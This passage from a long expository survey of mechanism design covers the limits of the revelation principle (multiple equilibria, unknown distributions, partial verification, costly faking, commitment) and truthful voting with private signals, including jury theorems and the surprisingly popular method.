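$$(100-b)+(100-c) \ge 100-a.$$

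Adding the two inequalities gives $b - a \le 50$. But a buyer with value $20 will not pay more than $20, and a seller with value $80 will not accept less than $80, so $b - a$ is at least 60. No prices meet all these conditions.

It follows that if both sides can refuse to trade at a loss, no form of haggling has a Bayes Nash equilibrium in which every beneficial trade takes place. Some beneficial trades have to fail so that pretending to be reluctant carries a risk. Myerson finds that the best plan that treats the two sides alike completes a trade only five times in six when the two values are $0 and $20, or $80 and $100. Overall, a beneficial trade fails with probability 1/12.

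Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove a general theorem of this kind for values that can lie anywhere in a range. Without an outside subsidy, no mechanism in which both sides willingly take part can guarantee trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. They prove it for Bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms, but it applies much more widely. In an example from Ohio State University lecture notes, the buyer and seller each name a price and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. The theorem applies to every Bayes Nash equilibrium of this procedure, even though neither side reports a value.

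An impossibility proof of this kind applies only to the solution concept it uses. Green and Laffont showed that no strategy-proof mechanism can always choose the outcome with the highest total utility and also make everyone's payments add up to zero. A mechanism due to Claude d'Aspremont, Louis-André Gérard-Varet and Kenneth Arrow does both, but it makes truth-telling only a Bayes Nash equilibrium.

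### What the type has to contain

In a direct mechanism, a truthful report is the person's true type. A bidder with value 0.8 who bids 0.4 in a first-price auction is not lying, but she would be lying if she reported 0.4 to the mechanism that halves reports.

This definition of truth is clear, but both proofs assume that a person's type determines the report they send in $g$. If two people of the same type sent different reports, $h$ could not compute each person's report from their type. The type must therefore include everything the original strategies depended on, and the direct mechanism must either collect that information or already have it.

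In the auction, this includes the bidders' beliefs about each other's values. Suppose both bidders think high values are more common, so that the other's value is below $x$ with probability $x^2$. In the first-price auction, they now bid two thirds of their values instead of half. If the direct mechanism still bids half of each report, a bidder with value $v$ who reports $r$ has an expected gain of $r^2(v - r/2)$, which is highest at $r = 4v/3$. A bidder with value 0.6 will therefore report 0.8, so that the mechanism bids 0.4 for her.

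Dasgupta and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the designer knows what each type believes, perhaps because everyone has seen the same historical records. Without that assumption, beliefs must be part of the reported type, as they are in Harsanyi's full type. The alternative is a mechanism in which truth-telling is an equilibrium whatever people believe, but Dasgupta and colleagues prove that such a mechanism must be strategy-proof. If a person could gain by lying for even one combination of the others' types, they would lie when certain of that combination.

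In the part of their paper on dominant strategies, a person's type determines a ranking of the outcomes. In the part on Bayes Nash equilibrium, it determines a utility function, because people who are unsure of one another's types have to compare lotteries.

### Why a ranking may not be enough

Suppose again that a mechanism lets one person choose between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. If she ranks A over B over C, her choice depends on her utilities, so the revelation principle gives a direct mechanism in which she reports those utilities, scaled so that A is worth 10 and C is worth 0. The mechanism selects B if B is worth more than 5 and flips the coin if B is worth less.

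A direct mechanism in which she reports only her ranking cannot do this, because it must give her the same lottery whichever option she would have chosen.

In the original mechanism, an agent makes a single choice between two options, but in the direct version the agent reports a utility function. Most of that information goes unused, since the mechanism treats (10, 9, 0) and (10, 6, 0) alike. The designer could ask only whether B is worth more than 5, but that is equivalent to the original question.

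Ordinary ballots can lead to the same result. In the earlier election example, each voter named one alternative and thought a vote for B was twice as likely as a vote for A to prevent C from winning. A voter who ranks A over B over C then votes for B if B is worth more than 5 on the same scale. If voting this way is an equilibrium, voters have to report their utilities in the direct mechanism, even though they name only one alternative on the ballot.

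So the principle allows a designer to ask for rankings alone when the original strategies depend only on rankings, but not in general. If each person's report $\sigma_i(R_i)$ depends only on their ranking $R_i$, the designer can ask for $R_i$ and have the direct mechanism compute the report. The proofs then work as before, because a false ranking produces only a report that the person could already have sent. For instance, in a majority vote between two alternatives, each person has a dominant vote that depends only on which alternative they prefer.

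If the strategies depend on a ranking and a signal, participants in the direct mechanism have to report both. Suppose the housing vote has an equilibrium in which landlords accept on h and reject on l, and tenants do the opposite. In the direct mechanism, residents would report whether they are landlords or tenants and which signal they received, but not how much they care about the result.

The relevant condition is that the strategies are ordinal, not that the designer's goal is. Carroll later gave an example of a goal that depends only on people's rankings, but that a mechanism can achieve only if their choices also depend on how strongly they prefer one outcome to another.

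## 1985 to 2026: where the revelation principle fails

The revelation principle guarantees that the direct mechanism has a truthful equilibrium with the right outcome, but not that people will play it. Its proofs also assume that the designer knows what people believe about one another, and that anybody can claim to be any type at no cost. Since the 1980s, economists and computer scientists have worked out what goes wrong when these assumptions fail and, in several cases, how to repair the principle.

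### When everybody may as well lie

A direct mechanism can have equilibria in which people lie, as Dasgupta and colleagues warned in 1979. Repullo (1985), in *Implementation in Dominant Strategies under Complete and Incomplete Information*, gives an example in which lying is even a dominant strategy. Two people, whom we can call Ann and Ben, are each of type 0 or type 1. The designer wants outcome a if both are of type 0, b if only Ben is of type 1, c if only Ann is, and d if both are. The direct mechanism is this:

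| | Ben reports 0 | Ben reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann reports 0** | a | b |
| **Ann reports 1** | c | d |

If Ann is of type 0, she gets a utility of 2 from a or c and 4 from b or d. Only Ben's report affects her utility, so both of her own reports are dominant. If Ben is of type 0, he gets 2 from a or b and 4 from c or d, so only Ann's report affects his utility. When both are of type 0, the outcome is a if both tell the truth, which gives each of them 2, and d if both lie, which gives each of them 4. The designer wanted a, but neither Ann nor Ben has any reason to help produce it.

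Repullo derives this direct mechanism from a larger one, in which each person has a third possible report:

| | Ben reports 0 | Ben reports 1 | Ben sends the third report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann reports 0** | a | b | b |
| **Ann reports 1** | c | d | c |
| **Ann sends the third report** | c | b | a |

Neither person has a reason to send the third report, but the chance that the other might send it makes lying risky. If Ben sent it, Ann with type 0 would get 4 by reporting 0 and only 2 by reporting 1. Honesty is now the only dominant strategy for both Ann and Ben. The revelation principle's construction drops the third report because no type uses it, which makes lying dominant again.

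But the third report gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose Ann and Ben are both of type 0 and know it. If Ann expects Ben to report 1, she gets 4 whatever she does, so she may as well report 1 too. Both reporting 1 is therefore a *Nash equilibrium* of the larger mechanism, meaning that each report is a best reply to the other when the types are known. Repullo proves that whenever the direct mechanism has a bad outcome in dominant strategies that the original mechanism avoided, the original already had a Nash equilibrium with the same bad outcome.

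### Requiring every equilibrium to be good

*Full implementation* is the stricter standard that every equilibrium of a mechanism must give the outcome the designer wants. Even the second-price auction fails it when the bidders know each other's values. Suppose the item is worth 0.8 to the first bidder and 0.3 to the second, but the first bids 0.1 and the second bids 0.9. The second wins and pays 0.1, which is less than the item is worth to them. The first could win only by paying 0.9, which is more than it is worth to them. Neither can gain by changing their bid, so this is an equilibrium in which the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

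Here the direct mechanism need not be at a disadvantage. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, study rules for which some mechanism gives everybody a dominant strategy and also produces the right outcome in every Nash equilibrium. They prove that a rule $f$ has such a mechanism exactly when it is strategy-proof and has what they call the rectangular property. Let $u$ be the true utility functions and $\tilde u$ the reported ones. The property requires that

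$$\text{if } u_i\big(f(\tilde u_i,\tilde u_{-i})\big) = u_i\big(f(u_i,\tilde u_{-i})\big) \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } f(\tilde u)=f(u).$$

Under a strategy-proof rule, the truth is a best reply to anything the others report, so a set of lies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each liar does as well as they would by switching to the truth. The first half of the condition describes these cases, and the second half requires the outcome to be right in all of them. Since the condition concerns only $f$, the direct mechanism meets this standard if any mechanism does, and a revelation principle holds after all.

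Few rules qualify, though. Suppose people vote on a point along a line, each has a favourite point and likes others less the further they lie from it, and nobody makes payments. Saijo and colleagues show that every qualifying rule is then either dictatorial or inefficient, meaning it sometimes passes over an outcome that would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

### An experiment with good and bad equilibria

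In an experiment published in 2006, Timothy Cason, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato tested whether extra equilibria matter when everybody has a dominant strategy. They compared two strategy-proof mechanisms, only one of which has Nash equilibria besides the truthful one. Saijo and Yamato (2007) describe the experiment in detail in *セキュア遂行* (Japanese for "secure implementation").

The mechanism with many equilibria was the *pivotal mechanism*. Two people each report what a public project is worth to them, possibly a negative number, and the project goes ahead if the reports add up to at least zero. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the other person's reported loss from the change. In the experiment, the true values were −6 and 8. If both people report truthfully, the project goes ahead and its supporter pays a tax of 6, which leaves the opponent with −6 and the supporter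 with 2.

But suppose the opponent reports −15 and the supporter reports 0. The project fails, and the supporter could get it approved only by reporting at least 15 and paying a tax of 15 for something worth 8. This is a Nash equilibrium with the wrong decision. It also gives the two of them 0 in total instead of −4, because nobody pays tax. With 25 possible reports for each participant, 327 of the 625 pairs were Nash equilibria, and the project failed in 165 of those.

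The other mechanism sets the level of a public good. One person wants a level of 12 and the other wants 17, and each loses the square of the distance between the actual level and their favourite. Both report their favourites, and the mechanism chooses the average. It then charges each person the square of the distance between that average and the other's report. Misreporting by $e$ raises the sum of a person's loss and charge by $e^2/2$, whatever the other reports, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to tell the truth.

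Each mechanism had two sessions of 20 people, one in Tokyo in 1998 and one at Purdue University in 2003. Participants met a new partner in each round, with eight rounds in Tokyo and ten at Purdue, for a total of 180 pairs per mechanism. The experimenters showed participants only payoff tables so that the rules would not confuse them. Earlier work by Toshiji Kawagoe and Toru Mori suggested that this would help. Fewer than 20 percent of their participants reported truthfully in the pivotal mechanism when told only its rules, but nearly half did when they also saw a payoff table.

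Both members of the pair played a dominant strategy in 90 cases (50 percent) in the pivotal mechanism and in 146 cases (81 percent) in the mechanism with a single equilibrium. The difference was statistically significant in eight of the ten rounds, though only at the 10 percent level in two of those eight.

Only one of the 90 pivotal pairs that missed the dominant strategies, however, landed in a bad Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which the project failed. Another 60 landed in other Nash equilibria in which the project went ahead. The remaining 29 were not in equilibrium, and their projects failed too. A simpler explanation for the difference is that a lie in the pivotal mechanism often leaves the liar's payoff unchanged, while in the other mechanism all but the smallest lies reduce it. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from one based on the number of equilibria, because a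 mechanism in which many lies leave the payoff unchanged tends to have many equilibria. Saijo and Yamato remark that the pivotal mechanism looks fairly successful if one asks only for good Nash equilibria, which about nine pairs in ten reached in the later rounds.

### The revelation principle as optimism

If a mechanism has several equilibria, its designer needs a way to assign it a single value. A cautious designer might use the value of the worst equilibrium, and an optimistic one might use the value of the best. Whitmeyer considers every method that gives a value in the range from the worst to the best and varies continuously with the values of the equilibria. He proves that the designer can restrict attention to truthful direct mechanisms in every environment only if the method is to take the value of the best equilibrium.

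The easy direction is that an optimistic designer can take the best equilibrium of any mechanism, convert it into a truthful direct mechanism, and ignore the new mechanism's other equilibria. The other direction is new and requires an example in which any less optimistic designer does worse by using a direct mechanism.

Whitmeyer's example has two agents, each independently equally likely to be of type 0 or type 1. The outcome of the direct mechanism is the pair of types they report. Each agent gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if exactly one lies. The designer gets $b$ if both tell the truth, a smaller amount $a$ if both lie, and $(3a-b)/2$ if exactly one lies. With $b = 10$ and $a = 6$, this last amount is 4.

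The agents only want to do the same as each other. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium, which gives the designer 10, and so is both lying, which gives 6. In every other equilibrium each agent lies half the time, on average over types, and the designer expects

$$\tfrac14 b + \tfrac14 a + \tfrac12\cdot\frac{3a-b}{2} = a.$$

Whitmeyer chose the amount $(3a-b)/2$ so that this equals $a$, which makes $a$ and $b$ the only possible values.

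Now let each agent also send a message C, which leads to new outcomes. An agent's utilities are then as follows:

| | The other tells the truth | The other lies | The other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tell the truth** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Lie** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Send C** | −½ | 1 | −½ |

Sending C beats lying in every column, so nobody lies. Once lying is ruled out, telling the truth beats sending C in both remaining columns, so nobody sends C either. The only equilibrium is for both to tell the truth, and the designer gets 10 for certain. Unlike Repullo's third report, C removes the bad equilibrium altogether.

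A direct mechanism cannot include such a message. To give the designer 10, it must produce a different outcome for each of the four possible pairs of types. Each agent has only two possible reports, so all four pairs of reports are needed for these outcomes. The mechanism must therefore be the original one, perhaps with its labels swapped, and it still has the equilibrium in which both agents lie. A designer who values a mechanism at the average of its best and worst equilibria values this one at 8 and the one with C at 10. Whitmeyer also shows that other direct mechanisms cannot get arbitrarily close to 10 for such a designer.

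He covers longer lists of equilibrium values by using more types, arranged in a circle, with agents who want to shift their reports by the same number of places. He also gives a version with private values, in which an agent's utility does not depend on whether the other agent is lying, so the conclusion holds even in the simplest environments that theorists study.

The revelation principle is optimistic about which equilibrium participants will play, and whether that is reasonable depends on the use. An impossibility proof doesn't need this optimism, because if even the best equilibrium of every direct mechanism falls short, so does every equilibrium of every mechanism. But someone running an auction has to consider that bidders may play a worse equilibrium.

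### Removing bad equilibria with payments

Payments can remove the need to assume that people will play the truthful equilibrium when there are others. Suppose that values are private, types are independent, and each person's utility is the value of the outcome minus what they pay. Whitmeyer proves that if the designer can set payments freely, then for any equilibrium of any mechanism that people are willing to join, there is a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful and which gives the designer almost the same expected payoff.

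The construction starts from the usual direct mechanism and, with a small probability, replaces it with one in which lying always makes an agent worse off. This makes truth-telling strictly better than lying when the others are truthful. The designer then adds side bets on the reports. With two agents who are each equally likely to be of type 0 or 1, the bet is matching pennies, in which the first agent wins money if the reports match and the second wins if they differ.

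If the second agent is truthful, he reports 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The bet is then worth nothing on average to the first agent, whichever report she makes, so it gives her no reason to lie. But if he reported 1 seventy percent of the time and the stakes were large enough, she would always report 1 to win the bet, and he would then do better to report 0. In equilibrium, therefore, each report must appear about as often as the corresponding type.

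People could still lie in ways that cancel out, for instance if every type 0 claimed to be a 1 and every type 1 claimed to be a 0. But with private values, an agent cares only about how often the other agent makes each report, not whether the reports are true. If each report appears as often as it would under honesty, her best reply is to tell the truth, just as it would be with an honest partner, so everyone reports truthfully.

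The same argument would not work in the example with message C as it stands, because each agent there cares whether the other is lying. A practical objection is that the stakes may have to be very large. Whitmeyer multiplies one agent's bets by a number $K$ and everyone else's by $K^2$, and shows only that some finite $K$ is large enough. The agents must also be indifferent to risk, since they would otherwise pay to avoid bets of that size.

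### A designer who does not know the probabilities

The direct mechanism that halves each reported value is truthful only if the bidders hold the right beliefs about each other's values. A first-price auction needs no adjustment when those beliefs change, because the bidders, who know the probabilities, adjust their own bids. A designer who does not know the probabilities may therefore lose something by requiring truthful reports.

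In 2018 the computer scientists Yiding Feng and Jason Hartline, studying auctions for bidders with limited budgets, introduced the *revelation gap* as a measure of this loss. It compares the best truthful mechanism with the best mechanism of any kind when a single mechanism has to perform well across a class of probability distributions. In 2021 Feng, Hartline and Yingkai Li showed that a gap also exists when the goal is to maximize a seller's revenue.

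Whitmeyer asks when the loss disappears. The designer now knows only that the true distribution belongs to some set, while the agents know the distribution itself. A direct mechanism that is truthful under one distribution in the set will be truthful under the others if they all give each type the same beliefs about the other agents. Whitmeyer calls this condition *common interim beliefs* and shows that the revelation principle cannot hold in general without it.

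When at least two agents each have more than one type, common interim beliefs require the designer to know the distribution. To see why, take two distributions $p$ and $q$ in the set. If each type of agent $i$ has the same beliefs under both, the ratio $p(t)/q(t)$ can depend only on $i$'s own type. If the same is true of agent $j$, the ratio can depend only on $j$'s type. The ratio must therefore be constant, and since $p$ and $q$ each sum to 1, the constant is 1, so $p = q$.

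Even where the condition holds, the designer must be optimistic in a second way. Suppose a committee must choose between decisions 0 and 1. The committee and its adviser each get 10 if the decision matches an applicant's type and 0 if it does not, while the applicant prefers decision 0 whatever their type. The adviser has no private type but knows the odds, which are either 80 percent for type 0 or 80 percent for type 1. If the committee lets the adviser decide, it expects a payoff of 8 whichever odds hold.

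In a truthful direct mechanism, only the applicant has anything to report. Both types of applicant want decision 0, so the mechanism must choose it with the same probability whatever the applicant reports. Always choosing 0 is worth 8 to the committee if the odds favour type 0 but only 2 if they favour type 1, and tossing a coin is worth 5. Only a committee that assumes the favourable odds would rate any of these mechanisms as highly as asking the adviser.

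The adviser's knowledge is lost because it is not part of any agent's type. If agents report the distribution as well as their types, the principle again needs only the optimistic assumption that they play the desired equilibrium, but their reports become much longer.

### When the designer learns from the reports

A designer who does not know the distribution might hope to learn it from the reports. This creates a different problem for the revelation principle, which *Stable Mechanisms* (Feng and Liu, 2026) addresses. The usual conversion to a direct mechanism preserves outcomes but changes what the designer learns. A shop that posts a price learns only what share of its customers are willing to pay it. In the equivalent direct mechanism, every customer reports what the item is worth to them, so the shop learns the whole distribution.

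Feng and Liu restore the equivalence with a "fictitious revelation principle". Any incentive-compatible mechanism corresponds to a direct mechanism in which people report truthfully to a filter, which removes some information before the designer sees the reports. For the posted price, the filter passes on only whether each value is above or below the price. The filter is purely theoretical, but it lets theorists study all mechanisms in one format without assuming the designer learns more than the original mechanism would have revealed.

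They use it to ask which mechanisms could still be optimal given the data those mechanisms generate. A mechanism is *stable* if it is optimal under at least one distribution that fits the observed messages, and *robustly stable* if it remains stable whenever a little more information about the true distribution becomes known. For a seller with one product, a posted price is robustly stable exactly when it is a local maximum of revenue, so that no nearby price earns more.

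Such a price can be far from the best one. Suppose six in ten customers value the product at about $3 and four in ten at about $10. A price just under $3 earns nearly $3 per customer, and a price just under $10 earns nearly $4. A seller who charges the lower price sees almost everybody buy. These sales are consistent with the belief that nobody values the product at more than about $3, so the low price can persist. This cannot happen if revenue has only one peak, and the robustly stable mechanisms are then the ones that would be optimal if the seller knew the distribution.

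### Reports that some people cannot make

The proof that nobody gains by lying to the direct mechanism assumes that a lie only produces a report that the person could have sent in the original mechanism. That is no longer true if some types cannot imitate others. For example, a traveller can pretend to have arrived later than she did by waiting outside, but she cannot pretend to have arrived earlier. The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1986 that the revelation principle can fail under this kind of *partial verification*.

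Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, give an example with three types of applicant, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, in increasing order of quality. $x_1$ can pose as $x_2$, and $x_2$ can pose as $x_3$, but $x_1$ cannot pose as $x_3$. Every applicant wants to be admitted, but the designer wants to admit only $x_2$ and $x_3$.

Suppose the designer admits only those who report $x_3$. Type $x_3$ reports honestly and gets in. Type $x_2$ also gets in by reporting $x_3$. Type $x_1$ cannot report $x_3$ and stays out. This is the outcome the designer wanted, but it requires $x_2$ to lie.

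No truthful mechanism does the same. To admit an honest $x_2$, the designer must admit anyone who reports $x_2$, so $x_1$ will report $x_2$ and get in too. Lotteries do not help, because $x_1$ can still report $x_2$ and get the same chance of admission.

Building the direct mechanism anyway shows where the proof breaks down. Type $x_2$ would have posed as $x_3$, so the direct mechanism treats a report of $x_2$ as a report of $x_3$ and admits whoever made it. Type $x_1$ can therefore get in by reporting $x_2$, even though $x_1$ could not have reported $x_3$ directly.

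The example depends on $x_1$ being unable to pose as $x_3$. If it could, admitting people who report $x_3$ would let $x_1$ in too, and the non-truthful mechanism would lose its advantage. Andrew Kephart and Vincent Conitzer proved the general result in 2016. As Zhang and colleagues state the theorem, the revelation principle holds in this setting if and only if the relation is transitive, meaning that whenever one type can pose as a second, and the second as a third, the first can also pose as the third. Green and Laffont had already given a condition of this kind, the *nested range condition*, under which truthful mechanisms can achieve everything that non-truthful ones can.

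Hiding evidence is a common form of misreporting that does meet the condition. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) consider American college applicants who may have taken the SAT, the ACT or both, and who can leave out a score. An applicant who can drop one score and then another can also drop both at once, so the relation is transitive. The college can therefore restrict itself to rules under which no applicant gains by hiding a score.

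Hiding scores can still hurt the college. In their example, each score is high or low, and the college would ideally admit an applicant who took only the ACT and did well, but reject one with a high ACT and a low SAT. It cannot do both, because the second applicant would leave out the SAT. Given the proportions of applicants in the example, the college does best to reject both. The revelation principle guarantees only that no other rule, truthful or not, would do better.

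Good mechanisms are also harder to find without the revelation principle. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best mechanism is then NP-hard, even when there are only two outcomes and everybody has the same preferences. NP-hard means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. When everybody has the same preferences, a fast algorithm can find the best truthful mechanism that does not use chance. But in a case like the three-type chain, that mechanism may not be the best one overall.

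### Reports that cost something to fake

Many lies are possible but take effort or expense. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, mention families who submit fake addresses to get into a better school and doctors who escalate treatment to move a patient up an organ waiting list.

Such costs can cause the same failure. Suppose in the three-type example that admission is worth 10 to every applicant, and that looking one step better costs 6 and two steps better costs 12. If the designer admits only those who appear to be $x_3$, type $x_2$ pays 6 to get in and $x_1$ stays away, because 12 is more than admission is worth. A truthful mechanism that keeps $x_1$ out can admit $x_2$ at most 60 percent of the time, because at any higher probability $x_1$ would pay 6 to pose as $x_2$. The designer must either admit fewer good applicants or have some of them waste money on looking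 better than they are.

Perez-Richet and Skreta recover a revelation principle by separating a person's report from the evidence they submit. Anyone can freely report anything, while submitting evidence is an action, like a manager's effort in Myerson's 1982 model. A person first reports their type, including the score they would have without any manipulation. The mechanism then recommends a score to submit, and its decision depends on the score the person actually submits. By Myerson's theorem, the designer can restrict attention to mechanisms in which people report honestly and follow the recommendation.

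In the three-type chain, an applicant of type $x_2$ would report that type truthfully and be told to submit evidence of being $x_3$. An applicant of type $x_1$ could also claim to be $x_2$ and receive the same recommendation, but would either be unable to follow it or lose more than they gained by doing so. This restores the revelation principle but doesn't eliminate forgery, because applicants who report their types truthfully to the mechanism may still be told to submit false documents.

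### Long reports and hard choices

A direct mechanism may require a report too long for anybody to write down. In an auction of 30 different items, a bidder may have to report a separate value for each of more than a billion possible bundles. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm argued in 2004 that mechanisms with several rounds can need far less communication, because each question can depend on the earlier answers. They also questioned the preference for truthful mechanisms. In some of their examples, the best truthful mechanism requires the designer to solve an intractable problem, while a non-truthful mechanism passes the problem to one of the participants. The designer then does as well as under the truthful mechanism if the participant can solve the problem, and better otherwise. The usual proof of the revelation principle doesn't cover this possibility because it relies on people always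 finding their best report.

Even a dominant strategy can be hard to recognize. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, a bidder with value 0.8 might lose and gain nothing if she bids 0.8, and might win at a price near zero if she bids 1, so it takes some thought to see that the higher bid never helps. The choice is easier if the price instead rises until only one bidder is left. While it is below 0.8, leaving gives her nothing and staying until 0.8 cannot give her less. In 2017 Shengwu Li called a strategy *obviously dominant* if, wherever a person might first depart from it, the worst that can happen if she keeps to it is at least as good as the best that can happen if she departs. The rising-price auction has such a strategy and the sealed-bid auction does not, although the two are equivalent under the revelation principle, and Li's experimental subjects made fewer mistakes in the rising-price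 auction. But Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) tested an obviously strategy-proof mechanism that did no better than the direct one, whereas showing people provisional results before their reports became final helped a great deal.

The standard principle also assumes that the designer will keep to the announced rule and has no rivals. An employer who learns that a job is easy for a worker may then raise the target, so the worker has a reason to keep quiet. Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz showed in 2001 that when there is one participant and one designer who cannot commit to a rule, it is still enough to ask the participant to report a type, but the participant may sometimes have to misreport it. When several sellers compete, a buyer also knows what the others are offering, and a seller can gain by asking about those offers. Larry Epstein and Michael Peters proved a revelation principle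 for this case in 1999, in which buyers report on the competing mechanisms as well as their own preferences.

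## 1996 to 2025: truthful voting when voters hold private signals

When nobody knows the state of the world, a vote can express a preference, evidence, or both. The Marquis de Condorcet began the mathematical study of such elections in 1785 by considering a group choosing between two alternatives, one of which is right for everybody. Each member independently votes for the right one with probability $p$. Condorcet's *jury theorem* is that the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows if $p$ is above one half, and 0 if $p$ is below. With $p = 0.6$, a majority of 11 people is right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

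The housing vote has the same structure if all the residents are landlords. If they vote as their signals suggest, the theorem applies to each state separately, but it only assumes that they will vote this way. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that voting on one's own signal need not be an equilibrium, even when all voters want the same thing.

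### Voting against one's own evidence

In the earlier community of eleven landlords, one with signal h did better to vote Reject, because a tie among the others was strong evidence for L. The size of the community makes little difference to this conclusion. Let h again have probability 0.9 in state H and 0.4 in state L, with equally likely states and equally bad mistakes. If $2m$ neighbours follow their signals and tie, a landlord with signal h faces these odds of L against H:

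$$\frac{0.4}{0.9}\left(\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{0.9\times 0.1}\right)^m = \frac{4}{9}\left(\frac{8}{3}\right)^m.$$

Even in a committee of three, where $m$ is 1, the odds are 32 to 27, so she should vote Reject.

Ties become rare as the community grows, so she gains less by doing this. If she always votes Reject while the others follow their signals, the chance of a right decision rises by about 4 percentage points in a community of 11, by 0.2 points in a community of 101, and by less than one in a hundred billion in a community of 1,001. If all the landlords always voted Reject, the tax would fail even in state H.

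Another way to restore the equilibrium is to change the number of votes required. Kattwinkel and Winter's *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2026) shows that voters with a common goal will follow their signals if the cutoff is the one they would choose. In the community of eleven, H is about three times as likely as L if eight residents received h, but less than a quarter as likely if only seven did. If the tax needs eight votes, a landlord's vote matters only when exactly seven others vote Accept, and then she wants the tax if her own signal is h and not if it is l. Voting by signal is therefore an equilibrium, and it leads to the right decision about 98 percent of the time in state H and 97 percent in state L.

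The right cutoff depends on utilities, even though residents report only their signals. If wrongly accepting the tax were five times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the landlords would want a cutoff of nine.

Kattwinkel and Winter mainly study designers who disagree with the voters, such as a lawmaker who wants more certainty of guilt than the jurors do. If the lawmaker raises the number of votes required to convict, a juror whose signal points to innocence will vote to convict, because that vote is decisive only when the other votes already give the juror enough evidence of guilt. They prove that the lawmaker's best mechanism convicts only if the number of votes to convict falls between a lower and an upper limit. A juror who falsely votes to convict then risks pushing the total past the upper limit and causing an acquittal. The Talmud contains a similar rule, under which a court acquitted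 a defendant in a capital case if every judge found the defendant guilty.

The 1996 result also depends on the kinds of voters in the model. *Sincere voting in large elections* (Acharya and Meirowitz, 2017) reverses it in a model that adds voters who receive no evidence for either alternative.

### Informative and sincere voting

*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of voting on one's own evidence. A vote is *informative* if it follows the signal, with Accept for h and Reject for l. A vote is *sincere* if the voter chooses as she would if the decision were hers alone, given her signal, prior beliefs and utilities.

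Informative voting requires nothing but the signal, while sincere voting also depends on utilities. Suppose that the states are equally likely and that h has probability 0.75 in state H and 0.5 in state L. After signal h, the probability of H is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.75}{0.5\times 0.75 + 0.5\times 0.5} = 0.6.$$

Two landlords with the same ordinal type and the same signal can have different sincere votes. Suppose the first gains 1 from a right decision in either state. She expects 0.6 from acceptance and 0.4 from rejection, so her sincere vote is Accept. The second gains 1 from a right decision in H and 5 from a right decision in L. He expects 0.6 from acceptance and 0.4 × 5 = 2 from rejection, so his sincere vote is Reject.

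The probability of H after signal l is one third. A landlord's sincere vote therefore follows her signal only if a right decision in L is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 times as much to her as a right decision in H. Below that range she always votes Accept, and above it she always votes Reject.

Neither kind of voting reliably produces the informed majority decision. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, signals are right 80 percent of the time, and every voter gains 5 from accepting in state H but only 1 from rejecting in state L. A voter who receives signal l still prefers to accept, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If all the voters vote sincerely, they therefore accept in both states, even though their combined signals would almost certainly reveal the state.

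Informative voting succeeds in a large electorate only if the share of votes needed for acceptance lies strictly between the probabilities of h in the two states. If those probabilities are 0.75 and 0.5, simple majority rule fails because about half the residents receive h in state L, which makes acceptance and rejection about equally likely. Requiring 60 percent of the votes would work, but the designer would have to know the probabilities to choose that figure.

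### The surprisingly popular answer

The voters may know these probabilities even if the designer does not. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this by asking people to answer a question and predict how others will answer it. Their method selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

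The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 90 percent would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 percent say yes when it is not. People know both figures but not which applies, so they predict a share between the two. The actual share of 60 percent is lower than predicted, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

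No method that uses only people's votes and confidence can always find the right answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions. On both, two thirds of respondents answer yes, those who say yes are 2/3 sure, and those who say no are 5/6 sure. But the right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. This is possible because the questions differ in respondents' initial beliefs and in how common each answer would be if yes or no were correct. Asking respondents to predict the vote would distinguish the two questions. Depending on their own answer, they expect a yes share of 71 or 86 percent on the first and 25 or 50 percent on the second.

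The researchers tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The improvement was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so could rarely overturn the majority.

These respondents had no stake in which answer won. Prelec and colleagues warn that on controversial topics, people might dishonestly predict low support for the answer they favour, to make its actual support look surprising. They suggest rewarding accurate predictions, but elections usually offer no such rewards, and voters care about the result.

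### A questionnaire for voters who care about the result

In *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, Grant Schoenebeck and Biaoshuai Tao adapted the method to such voters in 2021. Their example is a university department deciding whether to hire a candidate of high quality (H) or low quality (L). *Friendly* voters want to hire the candidate in both states, *unfriendly* voters want to reject the candidate in both, and *contingent* voters want the decision to match the state. Each voter interviews the candidate and receives a signal. The questionnaire then offers four answers:

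- I want to accept the candidate, whatever my colleagues think.
- I want to reject the candidate, whatever my colleagues think.
- The interview made me more inclined to accept.
- The interview made me more inclined to reject.

Anyone who chooses one of the last two answers also predicts what share of the department will choose the first or the third.

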